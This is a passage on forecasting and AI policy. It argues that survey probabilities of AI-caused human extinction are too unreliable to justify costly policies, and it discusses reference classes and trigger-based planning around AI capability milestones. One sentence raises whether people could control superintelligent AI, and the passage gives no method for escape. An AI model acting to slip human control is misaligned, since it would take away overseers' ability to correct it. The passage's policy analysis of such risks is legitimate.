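Some surveys ask about unprecedented outcomes, such as AI causing human extinction. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that probabilities for such outcomes are guesses. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents involving similar drivers, but there is no comparable set of cases for extinction caused by AI. Animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution reveal little about whether people will build superintelligent AI or be able to control it. There is also no reliable theory for calculating the risk, as there is for asteroid impacts. The essay concludes that governments shouldn't justify costly policies with these numbers, because they can't explain to the public where the numbers came from.

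The XPT's public surveys strongly support this argument. The median probability of extinction caused by AI was 2% in one version and 1 in 30 million in the other. A government could justify very different policies depending on which figure it used, and no past results can show which is closer to the truth.

The essay quotes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who argues that events that seem unique often belong to a wider class. For example, before 2015 no country had left the eurozone, but many had withdrawn from international agreements. The essay replies that extinction is much further from any precedent. This seems right, and Tetlock's argument is more useful for intermediate steps. For instance, nobody has seen an AI system complete a software project that takes humans a month, but researchers can measure how the length of the projects AI systems can complete has grown. The essay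 doesn't object to such forecasting, and one of its authors advises LEAP.

Sarma and colleagues argue instead that governments can use forecasts without trusting exact probabilities. Defence planners prepare for an attack if it is plausible and would be serious, even if they disagree about how likely it is. Governments could do the same for AI by deciding in advance which developments would lead them to act, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. Researchers can ask survey respondents when each development will happen and later score their answers.

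Planners who use this approach still have to judge roughly how plausible a scenario is, because money spent preparing for one scenario isn't available for another. Governments ignore some conceivable disasters, such as an alien invasion, because they seem too unlikely. Planners should give reasons for these judgements. They can use a survey's median extinction probability to gauge how worried people are, but not as a substitute for those reasons.
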